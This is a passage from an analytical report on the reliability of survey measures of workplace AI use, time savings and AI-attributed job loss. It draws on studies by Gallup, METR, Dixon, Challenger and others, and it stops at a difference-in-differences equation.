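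The Census Bureau replaced its old question outright, and Ramp reports that one of the Bureau's economists opposed the change because it would end the record of growth since 2023. Researchers can try to join the two series, but the result depends on the method. The table shows two simple conversions of the old question's figures for September 2024 and September 2025, as implied by Allen's growth rates.

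| Method | September 2024 | September 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old question, unadjusted | 5.7% | 9.6% | 68% |
| Multiply old figures by 1.7 | 9.7% | 16.3% | 68% |
| Add 7 points to old figures | 12.7% | 16.6% | 31% |

Both methods match the new series in late 2025, but one shows adoption growing by two-thirds over the year and the other by less than a third. The results by industry don't show which method is right, because both the multiplier and the number of points differed between manufacturing and professional services.

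Overlapping the old and new questions would have been easy with about 20,000 responses in each two-week round. Asking a random half of respondents the old question for one round would have measured the overall difference to within about a point, and repeating that a year later would have shown whether the difference was stable.

Smaller surveys have a harder time detecting wording effects. Epoch AI's monthly tracker covers about 2,000 adults, of whom perhaps 1,300 have jobs. If half of those workers got the old wording and half got the new one, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of more than five points, so the survey could miss an effect as large as the one Bick and colleagues found. Epoch AI would need to combine about six monthly rounds to bring the margin down to roughly two points.

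Even if the wording stays the same, a question can gradually come to mean something different because, as Goldschlag points out, people's understanding of AI can change as the technology develops. Someone who thought of voice recognition when asked about AI in 2023 may think only of chatbots in 2026. Randomly splitting respondents between two wordings wouldn't detect this change, because it would affect both groups.

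## How well do workers remember and admit what happened at work?

A customer service representative who is asked how much time AI saved them last week has to understand the question, remember what happened, estimate the time saved, and decide what answer to give. Survey methodologists divide the process into roughly these steps because a different error can occur at each one.

The representative misunderstands the question if they don't count suggested replies as AI, though better wording can partly fix that. They may also misremember, because forty small uses of AI have blurred together or something from three weeks ago feels like last week. Researchers call this recall bias. The representative has to estimate the minutes saved rather than recall them, by comparing the week with an imagined one without AI. Finally, they may edit the answer, for example by playing down AI use that might look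 lazy, which researchers call social desirability bias.

### Forgetting a lost job

Many people stop reporting a job loss within a few years, even though it ought to be easy to remember. Since 1984, the US government has regularly added a set of questions called the Displaced Worker Survey to the Current Population Survey. In the early rounds, interviewers asked about jobs lost in the previous five years for reasons such as plant closures and layoffs. *Retrospective Bias in the Displaced Worker Surveys* (Evans and Leighton, 1995) found that the survey undercounted people who had lost jobs by about a third because their memories faded.

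Researchers can see this forgetting because the surveys cover overlapping years. People who lost a job in 1983 could report it in the 1984, 1986 and 1988 surveys. The true number of losses in 1983 is fixed, so if the surveys showed a million in 1984 and 800,000 in 1986 (invented figures), about 200,000 people would have forgotten the loss, misdated it or stopped thinking it worth mentioning.

A rough calculation shows how much a shorter window would help. If people stop reporting a loss at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year, and losses are spread evenly over time, the share that still turns up in a survey covering the past $T$ years is

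$$\frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

If people stop reporting losses at a constant rate $\lambda$, a shortfall of a third over five years implies that $\lambda$ is about 0.175, so roughly 16% of the people who still report a loss stop doing so each year. A three-year window, which the survey has used since 1994, would then miss about 22% of losses, and a one-year window about 8%. Both would miss more if people forget fastest in the first few months.

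Evans and Leighton also found that some demographic groups forgot more than others, which is a bigger problem for tracking AI. Suppose 6% of both younger and older workers lost a job, but the younger ones reported only half of their losses and the older ones nearly all of theirs. The survey would show younger workers losing jobs at about half the rate of older ones. The same error could distort a comparison between occupations that AI affects a lot and those it hardly affects, if different sorts of people work in them.

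Questions that ask people to look back also tend to undercount short periods of employment or unemployment, according to *The Impact of Survey and Questionnaire Design on Longitudinal Labor Force Measures* (1991), a Census Bureau working paper. A copywriter who lost a job to a chatbot and found another within three weeks might well not mention the gap a year later. If the first people to lose jobs to AI mostly find new ones quickly, surveys that look back over a long period will undercount them.

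People's memories of a lost job are fairly accurate. *Recall bias among displaced workers* (Oyer, 2004) analysed a similar survey and found that laid-off workers correctly recalled several features of the job but slightly overstated their old pay. That small error matters when researchers measure how much pay people lost. Someone who went from $1,000 a week to $950 has taken a 5% cut, but if they remember the old pay as $1,030, the cut looks like nearly 8%. The workers' explanations of why they lost the job were ambiguous, which suggests that surveys asking whether AI was responsible may get unclear answers even from workers who could know.

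### Misdating

Workers forget some events, but they can also misdate events and report ones that happened before the period a survey covers. Someone laid off fourteen months ago may report the layoff when asked about the past year, because it still feels recent. Survey researchers call this telescoping.

Misdated events distort a survey's count more when the survey asks about a shorter window. Suppose the number of layoffs is the same every month, and a third of the people laid off in the month just before the window wrongly place their layoff inside it. This adds about 3% to the count with a twelve-month window and 11% with a three-month window. The error would be even larger in a monthly survey that asks about the past month, which is the kind one would want for early warning. Shortening the window therefore reduces forgetting but increases the relative size of the misdating error, and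 no length eliminates both.

The usual remedy is to interview the same people repeatedly and ask only what has changed since last time. But according to the Census Bureau paper, repeated interviews seem to overstate change because people describe the same situation differently on different occasions. If 1,000 people have jobs in March and 10 lose them by April, job loss will look twice as common as it is if just 10 others are wrongly reported as having lost theirs.

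### Remembering everyday AI use

Chatbot use is harder to recall than a job loss because someone might use a chatbot twenty times a day, and people struggle to tell one occasion of a frequent, routine behaviour from another. The best evidence on this predates chatbots. *Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital Media Use* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined 106 results from 47 sources that had both self-reports and logs of people's behaviour, mostly on phones and social media.

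Of those results, 66 compared the amount of use people reported with the amount in the logs. The average correlation was 0.38, so the reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use between people (0.38 squared). If one person reports more use than another, that is therefore weak evidence that they use more. The other 40 results concerned questionnaires about excessive use, which correlated with the logs even less, at 0.25.

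Group averages were not much more accurate. In 49 comparisons, the average report fell within 5% of the logged average only three times. It was too high in 23 and too low in 23, so researchers can't fix the problem by scaling every survey up or down by the same amount. The logs aren't perfect either, since some count an app running in the background as use, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the gap.

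People may overestimate how long they use an app but underestimate how often. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared TikTok users' answers with their usage logs. About 60% of users gave a range for their time on the app that roughly matched the logs, and nearly all the rest overestimated it. For frequency, 74% were about right, and two-thirds of the rest underestimated it. Parry and colleagues found a similar difference between time and frequency, but it could have been due to chance. If the pattern holds for chatbots, workers will tend to overreport their hours with AI and underreport how often they use it.

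*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, is one of the few studies to directly compare people's reports of their chatbot use with logs. Voncken surveyed 93 people and invited them to donate their ChatGPT histories, then compared the survey answers of 24 donors with 24 donated histories. The two sources roughly agreed on how much people used ChatGPT, including sessions per day and minutes per session, but differed on how people used it. The share describing their typical prompt as a short paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the logs, which contained far more one-line prompts. The typical survey donor reported using ChatGPT for two broad kinds of task, while the typical history contained four. People seemed especially likely to leave out coding and translation.

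To protect privacy, Voncken did not link anyone's answers to that person's own history, so the agreement on amount is weaker evidence than it looks. If half the donors overstated their sessions by ten minutes and the other half understated them by ten, the two groups' averages would still match. With 24 people in each group, only very large differences show up clearly, though the 54-point difference is very large. Some of the extra tasks in the logs may also be sorting errors, since the software can add a task the person never did by misreading a single prompt.

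*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared what people said they used AI for with chat histories that the same people donated. When asking subjective personal questions was among a person's three most common uses, it was missing from their own account or near the bottom of it 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. After seeing the analysis of their chats, 92% agreed that it reflected their AI use accurately. People may have forgotten these questions or not wanted to mention them beforehand, and the results don't separate the two.

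Voncken's result on tasks is the more worrying one for tracking jobs. A representative who uses AI thirty times a week to translate a single sentence in an email may not think of translation as something AI does for them. Workers can more easily say whether they used AI at all last week, and these studies are much weaker evidence against surveys that ask only that.

### Estimating time saved

Asking how much time AI saved is harder still, because workers have to estimate how long the task would have taken without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can do this. The researchers, working with METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks. The tasks averaged two hours each and were on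 software projects the programmers had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI.

Before coin flips decided which tasks allowed AI, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 39%. Work that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119, but the programmers thought it had taken 80. Experts in economics predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%.

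The accurate figure also came from self-reports. After each task, the programmers wrote down how long it had taken, and most of them also recorded their screens, which let the researchers check the times. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they weren't bad at judging tasks in general. They were wrong only when they had to compare work they had done with work they hadn't. This suggests that surveys would do better to ask how long a particular recent task took and leave the comparison to researchers, ideally with some people randomly assigned to work without AI.

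Experiments on much simpler tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist, help explain the mistake. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked some participants to predict how long such tasks would take and timed others doing them. For working alone, people predicted 99 seconds, close to the actual 94. For working with a chatbot, they predicted 43 seconds, but the average was 86. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds, longer than people expected the whole task to take. The predicted saving was therefore about 56 seconds, while the actual saving was about 8. In another of the experiments, participants used AI on 47% of tasks, although a similar group had predicted 33%.

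Using AI did make the work feel easier, and people may confuse easier with faster. These estimates were predictions rather than memories, and experience didn't correct them, at least within a single session. People who had just been required to use AI were more likely than others to think it was the faster way to do the next tasks, and they chose it more often.

METR's later work changes the evidence on how AI affects programmers' speed more than the evidence on how well they judge that effect. In August 2025, METR started a second trial, with 57 programmers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less among the newcomers. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR thinks they probably understate the time AI saves, because a growing number of programmers refused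 to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The cut in pay to $50 an hour probably also discouraged participation.

So the slowdown describes early-2025 tools and is out of date. Belief and measurement differed by 39 points at the time, but nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with current tools. Some evidence also suggests that programmers know where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

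People's estimates have become much larger. In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and founders, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, which would mean spending 67% less time on a task. When METR asked instead how much more value they produced, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both could be true, because a researcher may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a day, but may never have bothered to build it without AI.

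METR is sceptical even of the lower figures. Its own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group it looked at. Seven people gave answers of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so enthusiasts could be heavily overrepresented.

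Subtracting 39 points from everyone's estimate would be a mistake. The customer-support agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied resolved more issues per hour with AI, so an agent who said it saved time would often be right. But the workers who told Lazer and colleagues how many hours a week AI saved them were answering the same difficult question as METR's programmers. Their answers are decent evidence that people find AI useful, but weak evidence of how many hours an employer could cut.

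### Admitting to AI use

Some people knowingly give wrong answers. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, tried to measure this with indirect questioning, which relies on people being more willing to talk about others than about themselves. They asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use of AI and that of their peers. About 60% said they used it, but about 90% said their peers did. Imas told Chicago Booth Review (*Why Students Lie About Using AI*, 2025) that the most common answer for the students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer for others was four to five.

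According to the University of Chicago, the researchers reasoned that every student is also somebody's peer, so both questions should produce about the same figure. They think shame explains most of the difference. When they asked a separate group of 98 undergraduates to explain the gap, many mentioned not wanting to seem lazy or unable to do the work.

Another explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that students may overestimate how much others use AI, as they tend to do with heavy drinking, drugs and casual sex, according to The Hechinger Report. It is easier to notice classmates using AI on their laptops than to notice those who aren't. Imas guesses that the true figure is about 90%, based partly on seeing ChatGPT on students' screens during class, but that kind of evidence might mislead both him and the students. The 98 explanations don't settle the question, because the students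 who gave them were guessing about other people's motives.

The two percentages may not be comparable. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of students believed that *the average student* used AI. If 60% of students use it, then the average student does, and fully informed students would all say yes. The 90% is the share of students who hold this belief about their peers, not an estimate of how many peers use AI. The gap in days per week is harder to dismiss, but it could still come from shame or misperception. The true share of users is probably somewhat above 60%, but the survey doesn't show how far above.

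List experiments give better evidence that students hide things, because they don't depend on what students believe about others. Researchers show a random half of respondents a list of, say, four harmless statements and ask only how many are true of them. The other half see the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as having used AI to cheat. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30% of people must have cheated, although nobody has admitted it individually. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) ran a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates and estimated that cheating with AI was nearly three times as common as students admitted when asked directly.

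Cheating is much more shameful than using AI, so a threefold gap is unlikely for ordinary use at work. People who hide their AI use from those around them may still be honest about it with researchers. In interviews for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), most of the 19 computing students openly described hiding their AI use from classmates and instructors, sometimes by closing tabs or dimming the screen.

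### Hiding and exaggerating at work

Most students who misreport their AI use probably understate it. Workers could go either way, depending on the employer. A representative has a reason to understate their use if their manager disapproves of AI, or if they expect the next layoffs to fall on people whose work a chatbot can do, but a reason to exaggerate it if their manager tracks AI use and praises the heaviest users. Imas expects the second kind of workplace to reverse the gap between self-reports and reports about others, so that workers claim more use for themselves than for their colleagues. Asking workers about both their own use and their colleagues' would therefore help show which pressure is stronger, although workers can misjudge their colleagues just as students misjudge their peers.

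Fear and enthusiasm may also bias answers to different questions. Workers might happily say they use AI every day because it sounds modern, but deny that it now does part of their job because admitting this could sound like a reason to cut the job. If so, surveys would overstate adoption and understate task displacement, and the understatement would grow as workers became more worried about layoffs.

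Workers' answers can depend on who is asking. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) is based on a survey of eleven teams at a software organisation, which commissioned the research and used a member of staff as the interviewer. The researchers warn that this may have influenced the answers, especially on sensitive topics, and that they can't tell by how much. An anonymous survey by an outside pollster should reduce this influence, but Ling and colleagues suspect that students understated their AI use even in an anonymous survey.

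Workers' honesty about using AI can also change over time, which would distort trends. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that workers were lying less about AI, based on a survey by WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use AI and other tools. This is thin evidence because WalkMe has an interest in the subject. But if fewer workers denied using AI, reported adoption would rise even if actual use did not. The same would happen if a new "AI" label led workers to recognise the suggested replies in their help-desk software as AI.

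A list experiment among workers could measure this, but it would need a large sample. With about 1,300 employed respondents, roughly the number in one round of Epoch AI's monthly tracker, the margin of error would be around ±11 percentage points. A sample that size could detect dishonesty on the scale that Nguyen and Goto found among students, but not a five-point change from one year to the next.

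## Can workers tell whether AI cost them a job?

A customer service representative who loses a job can answer every question about it honestly and still not know why it happened. Suppose a call centre starts using a chatbot for billing questions in January and lays off thirty representatives in June. The chatbot may have made them unnecessary, but the company may also have lost its biggest client in April and been about to cut the jobs anyway. AI cost the representatives their jobs only if they would still have them without it. Nobody can observe that directly, and the representatives know less than their managers about the reasons for the decision.

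Some people lose a job because of AI that was never used in their own work. A company might close its events team to pay for AI software, or keep the salesperson who handles twice as many accounts with AI and dismiss the one who doesn't use it. The dismissed workers would probably hear only about the budget.

Many laid-off workers hear very little from their employers. Resume Genius' *2026 AI Layoffs Report* (2026) covers 1,000 Americans who had been laid off in the previous two years. About a quarter had no warning, and 42% learned the news from a group announcement, a written message or losing access to company systems.

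### What laid-off workers told Gallup

In February 2026, Gallup surveyed more than 23,000 Americans about work, including 660 who were unemployed because of a layoff. It asked those 660 to describe in their own words the main reason they had lost their job. James and Pendell report in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* that 1% named AI or automation.

One per cent of 660 is about seven people. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit such a result, is about 0.4% to 2.2%, and weighting would widen it a little. Even at the top of that range, few laid-off workers blamed AI without being asked about it.

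Workers may have been wrong about why they lost their jobs. According to Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs*, the most common answers were restructuring (15%), budget and cost-cutting (11%) and the economy (11%). Another 3% said their employer had eliminated their role. "Restructuring" describes what a company did but not why. If AI was behind just one in ten of the answers about restructuring, cost-cutting or eliminated roles, the true share of job losses caused by AI would be about 4% instead of 1%. James and Pendell also warn that such explanations may hide AI's influence.

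### Do people who avoid AI get laid off more?

In a finding from the same survey that got more attention, 62% of the laid-off workers had used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of employed workers. The gap was widest in the technology industry. Gallup's statistical model put the probability of being laid off at about 18% for tech workers who used AI less than monthly and 6% for those who used it more often, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don't embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*.

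Gallup accounted for age, education, industry and time since the layoff, but there are several reasons to doubt that these people lost their jobs because they avoided AI. Gallup interviewed people who were still out of work, so the result reflects both the risk of losing a job and the time it takes to find another. Suppose 1% of AI users and 1% of non-users lose their jobs every month, but users find new ones in two months and non-users in six. At any one time, about 2% of users and 6% of non-users would be out of work. That is the same threefold gap, even though both groups were equally likely to be laid off.

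Timing could also explain part of the gap. Laid-off workers reported how much they had used AI in their previous job, which had ended more than a year earlier for one in five of them, while employed workers reported their use in February 2026. Regular AI use in the technology sector has grown a lot since 2023 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so people who left earlier would tend to report less of it. Gallup's adjustment for time since the layoff may not fully solve this, since employed people have no layoff date.

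Finally, technology companies employ recruiters and office managers as well as programmers. If companies cut recruiters first and recruiters use AI less, non-users will look more vulnerable even if using AI has no effect on who is laid off. The comparison also includes only about 86 laid-off tech workers (13% of 660).

Jim Harter, Gallup's chief workplace scientist, suggests two ways the link could be causal. Regular users may get more done, or employers may be watching how often people use AI. In either case, AI would have influenced who lost their job, perhaps without those people knowing. A salesperson dismissed because a colleague did twice as much with AI would probably have told Gallup that the reason was restructuring or cost-cutting.

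### Asking people who have a job

In *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling firm YouGov survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. One question asked whether they had "lost a job due to AI" since 2023, and gave the automation of their old job's tasks as an example. About 3% said yes, 95% said no and the rest weren't sure.

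That 3% is about 38 people, with a sampling error of about one point either way. It isn't comparable to Gallup's figure, which is a third as high. Gallup's is a share of laid-off people, while Dixon's is a share of everyone with a job, most of whom haven't lost one since 2023. Gallup also missed laid-off people who had already found new work, and Dixon missed those who were still out of work.

Dixon's figure is hard to reconcile with official statistics. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 3% would be nearly 5 million people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 7.4 million people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 because their workplace closed or moved, there wasn't enough work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. The bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) gives the reemployment rate for those who had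 held the lost job for at least three years. If the others found work at the same rate, about 5 million of the 7.4 million were back at work, and nearly all of them would have had to lose their old job to AI for Dixon's figure to be right.

Dixon's period is seven months longer than the official survey's, and the official survey probably misses about a fifth of losses because people forget them. Even after correcting for both, AI would have to account for almost two-thirds of the people who lost a job and found another for Dixon's figure to be right. That is very unlikely, given that a third of the long-tenured workers lost their jobs because a plant or company closed or moved, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*.

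The official count leaves out people whom an employer dismissed individually and freelancers who lost a client, so the true total could be higher. Some of Dixon's respondents may have had that sort of loss in mind. People seem to interpret "lost a job" loosely. Verasight's *Job loss affected more than one-in-ten Americans in the past year* found that 13.5% of adults said they had lost a job in the past 12 months, which would be about 35 million people. Employers reported 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026, or about 23 million a year at that rate, and the number of people affected would be lower because some lose more than one job in a year.

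Dixon notes that workers can't easily tell whether AI cost them a job, and that YouGov's panel is opt-in. Dixon's data could help with the second problem. The survey also asked whether people had got a job that didn't exist before AI (6% said yes) and whether they had got a promotion related to AI (9%). If many of the 38 people said yes to all three questions, they were probably ticking yes regardless of the question.

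### What comes to mind

Much of the difference between surveys of people who have lost jobs probably comes from how readily AI came to mind when they answered. Gallup left its respondents to think of AI themselves. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports how 139 people who had lost a job in the past year answered when asked directly whether AI or automation "played a role". Resume Genius also mentioned AI in its question.

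| Survey | Who answered | How the question raised AI | Share who blamed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, February 2026 | 660 people still unemployed after a layoff | Not at all; people gave the main reason in their own words | 1% |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | 139 people who had lost a job in the past year | Asked whether AI or automation played a role | 13%, and 14% unsure |
| Resume Genius, July 2026 | 1,000 people laid off in the past two years | Asked whether AI or automation played a role | 53% |
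| Dixon, summer 2026 | 1,250 employed people | Asked whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023 | 3% of all those employed |

The prompt can't explain the whole range from 1% to 53%. "Played a role" is a much weaker claim than "main reason", and Verasight's margin of error is about ten points. Resume Genius sells software for writing CVs and used an opt-in panel. Its questionnaire also seems to have had no "not sure" option, which would have pushed uncertain people to choose an answer. A fair test would ask a random half of one sample the open question and the other half the prompted one. Still, the difference is large and in the expected direction.

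Unlike the other surveys, Resume Genius's separated knowledge from suspicion. Of its respondents, 22% said their employer had told them that automation replaced them, and 31% suspected that AI was involved but had no confirmation. Suspicion varied more by age than confirmation did. Among respondents under 30, 39% only suspected AI and 27% said their employer had told them. Among those aged 46 to 61, the shares were 25% and 21%. Younger workers may have better grounds for suspicion, but they may also be quicker to think of AI as the cause.

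News coverage and worry, like a survey prompt, can lead workers to suspect AI. The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) quotes Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer in New Jersey who recently lost a job writing letters to government officials and suspects that AI played a part. That is quite plausible, since chatbots write letters well. But an advocacy group might also drop a freelancer because it ran out of money, and in 2016 Schalhoub would probably have suspected that instead.

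*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers fear technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. As AI becomes a more familiar explanation for job loss, more people are likely to give it, whether or not it is the right one. The same doubt applies to reports from people who work with job seekers. CareerForce's *AI's growing impact on Minnesota job seekers revealed in new survey* reports that 34% of the job-centre staff and partners who answered a survey said AI had affected their clients' work or job search in the past three months, up from 23% six months earlier.

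### Correcting for wrong answers

Workers can be wrong in two directions. Some lose a job to AI and don't report it, and others report it when something else was responsible. Let $p$ be the true share of people who lost a job to AI, $s$ the chance that a true case is reported, and $f$ the chance that anyone else reports one falsely. The share that turns up in the survey is

$$r = sp + f(1-p)$$

and solving for the true share gives

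$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

The table applies this to Dixon's 3%, first assuming that 80% of true cases are reported and then only 50%.

| Chance of a false report ($f$) | True share if $s$ = 80% | True share if $s$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.75% | 6% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 2% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% |

False reports matter so much because nearly everyone in the sample could make one. If $f$ is 2% and $s$ is 80%, about 16 of Dixon's 1,250 respondents lost a job to AI, and 13 of them said so. The other 1,234 would have produced about 25 false reports. Two-thirds of the reports would be wrong, although 98% of the people with nothing to report answered correctly. A false-report rate of 2% or 3% is quite possible on an opt-in panel, because some members rush through surveys and tend to say yes.

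Gallup's result has the opposite weakness. Its question was open and only 1% named AI, so $f$ can't be higher than 1%. But $s$ could be very low, since a worker has to know about AI's role, consider it the main reason and think to mention it. If half of the workers who lost their jobs to AI named it and nobody gave a false report, the true share of layoffs due to AI would be 2%. If only one in ten named it, the share would be 10%. So Gallup's figure is good evidence that few laid-off workers blame AI, but much weaker evidence that few layoffs are due to it.

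Researchers could estimate $f$ by putting the question to people who lost a job in 2021, when hardly any employer could have replaced someone with a chatbot. They could estimate $s$ by asking people whose employers have credibly said that AI replaced them. Either rate might change as AI becomes more prominent in the news, so researchers would need to repeat the measurements.

Asking about things workers can see would also help. The official survey of job losers asks whether the workplace closed, the work ran out or the employer abolished the position, which people can usually answer. It doesn't offer technology as a reason. A survey could also ask whether AI had taken over any of their tasks before they left, whether anyone now does the rest, and what their employer told them. Researchers would then have to judge the cause themselves, but they would have better evidence than a worker's guess.

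### Employers' reasons

Employers ought to know more than workers about why they cut jobs. The best-known count of their stated reasons comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work. US employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2026 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). They cited AI for 142,393 of them, or 21%, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

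News coverage contrasted figures like these with Gallup's 1%, but the two have very different denominators. Challenger counts announced cuts, which average about 63,000 a month, while employers make nearly 2 million layoffs and discharges a month. The cuts that employers attributed to AI come to about 13,000 a month, or 0.7% of all layoffs and discharges. This comparison is rough, because small firms rarely announce cuts and discharges include people fired for poor work. Still, most of the apparent gap between employers and workers comes from the choice of denominator.

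The monthly figures swing too much to be tracking AI's real effect on jobs. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 40% of that month's total, according to the exchange operator CME Group. In August they cited it for 3,462, about 7% (Trading Economics, *US Job Cuts Rise in August*). In November the share was 28% (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). A few large announcements can change the total substantially.

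Some of these cuts also haven't happened yet. Procter & Gamble said in November that it plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so most of the people affected still have their jobs. CME Group points out that announced cuts can include vacant positions and that some never happen. Plans involving AI seem especially likely to fall through. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32% of those surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but a year later only 14% reported a reduction.

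Employers have a reason to exaggerate AI's role, since "we are reorganising around AI" sounds better to investors than "sales are down" or "we hired too many people". Human Resources Director notes that some companies frame layoffs around AI when they use it only partially or only hope to use it. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told the publication that there is no sign in the data of AI replacing workers on a large scale (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

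Employers also have reasons to hide AI's role in job cuts, and New York's layoff notices suggest that they do so on official forms. Employers there must notify the state of mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation". The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so and none ticked the box. If AI had been a reason for 21% of those notices, its share of announced cuts, about 34 companies should have ticked it.

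The companies may have been telling the truth, since many gave reasons such as bankruptcy or the end of a contract. But the state never amended the law itself, so employers may have been unsure whether they had to answer, what counts as automation, and whether AI had to be the only reason. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* notes that admitting AI replaced people can also damage a company's reputation. A company can expect little benefit from mentioning AI in a mass-layoff notice to a government agency, whereas a press release reaches investors who may welcome automation.

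Connecticut has required employers to address AI in their layoff notices since October 2026, and a similar California law takes effect in July 2027, with quarterly public summaries. These laws should clarify whether an employer has to address AI, but not how a manager decides whether AI was the reason for a layoff that also saved money in a bad year.

Workers' answers partly depend on what employers tell them. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said that consumer-goods makers and insurers, not just technology companies, were citing AI as a reason for layoffs in November. If an insurer publicly attributes layoffs to AI, the people who lose their jobs will probably give the same reason in the next survey. Their answers would match the announcement only because both repeat the insurer's explanation.

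## Do workers' expectations of losing their job to AI come true?

The average American worker estimates a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. Records up to late 2025 show no clear rise in job loss in the occupations most exposed to AI, but the two years aren't over. Older research on job loss of any kind suggests that workers are fairly good at judging who is most at risk but greatly overestimate the risk.

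### A one-in-five chance

The 20% comes from Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. They ran six quarterly surveys between December 2024 and March 2026, with 25,146 American respondents, about 7,500 of whom used generative AI at work. They sampled respondents at random from Dynata, a commercial online panel, rather than from all workers.

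The survey asked respondents for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job "due to generative AI in the next two years". The average answer was 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among people who didn't. The question wasn't in the first round, and in the next four it went only to people who used AI at work. The March 2026 round was the first to put it to everyone who had heard of generative AI. Because the figures for non-users and for workers as a whole come from that round alone, they can't show whether fear of job loss is rising among all workers.

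Workers' estimates also vary widely around the average. About 53% of non-users and 40% of users put the risk below 5%, while 10% of users put it above 50%.

A 20% risk of losing a job to AI is hard to reconcile with workers' expectations of job loss overall. In 2024, respondents to the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13% on average. Over two years that is about 24%, so AI would have to account for more than four-fifths of all the job loss people expect. Naming AI in the question probably raised the answers, as it seems to do in surveys of laid-off workers.

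Fear was 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours a week of AI use at work, even among people of similar age and education in the same broad occupational group. The more fearful half of users were more likely to use AI for programming (17% against 13%) and much less likely to use it for writing (34% against 49%). Hartley and colleagues suggest that people who watch AI do the core of their job learn that it could replace them, whereas people who use it for drafting find it helpful.

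Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. Someone clicking at random through the survey's 35 tasks would select common ones, such as writing, too rarely and unusual ones too often, and would put their chance of losing their job at around 50%. The more fearful users were twice as likely to say they used AI for equipment maintenance (10% against 5%), which seems an unlikely use for a chatbot. The survey included attention checks, so careless answering is probably only part of the explanation.

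### Testing the fears against records

To test whether workers' fears were coming true, the researchers compared occupations rather than individual workers. They gave each of 85 occupational groups a theoretical exposure score based only on its tasks, then used that score to predict the group's adoption, the share of its workers who use AI. They didn't use actual adoption because struggling firms may push their staff to use AI, which would make AI look responsible for job cuts that were coming anyway.

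Their equation is a version of difference-in-differences in which every occupation gets a different dose of AI:

$$y_{ot} = \alpha_o + \delta_t + \beta\,(D_o \times \text{Post}_t) + \varepsilon_{ot}$$

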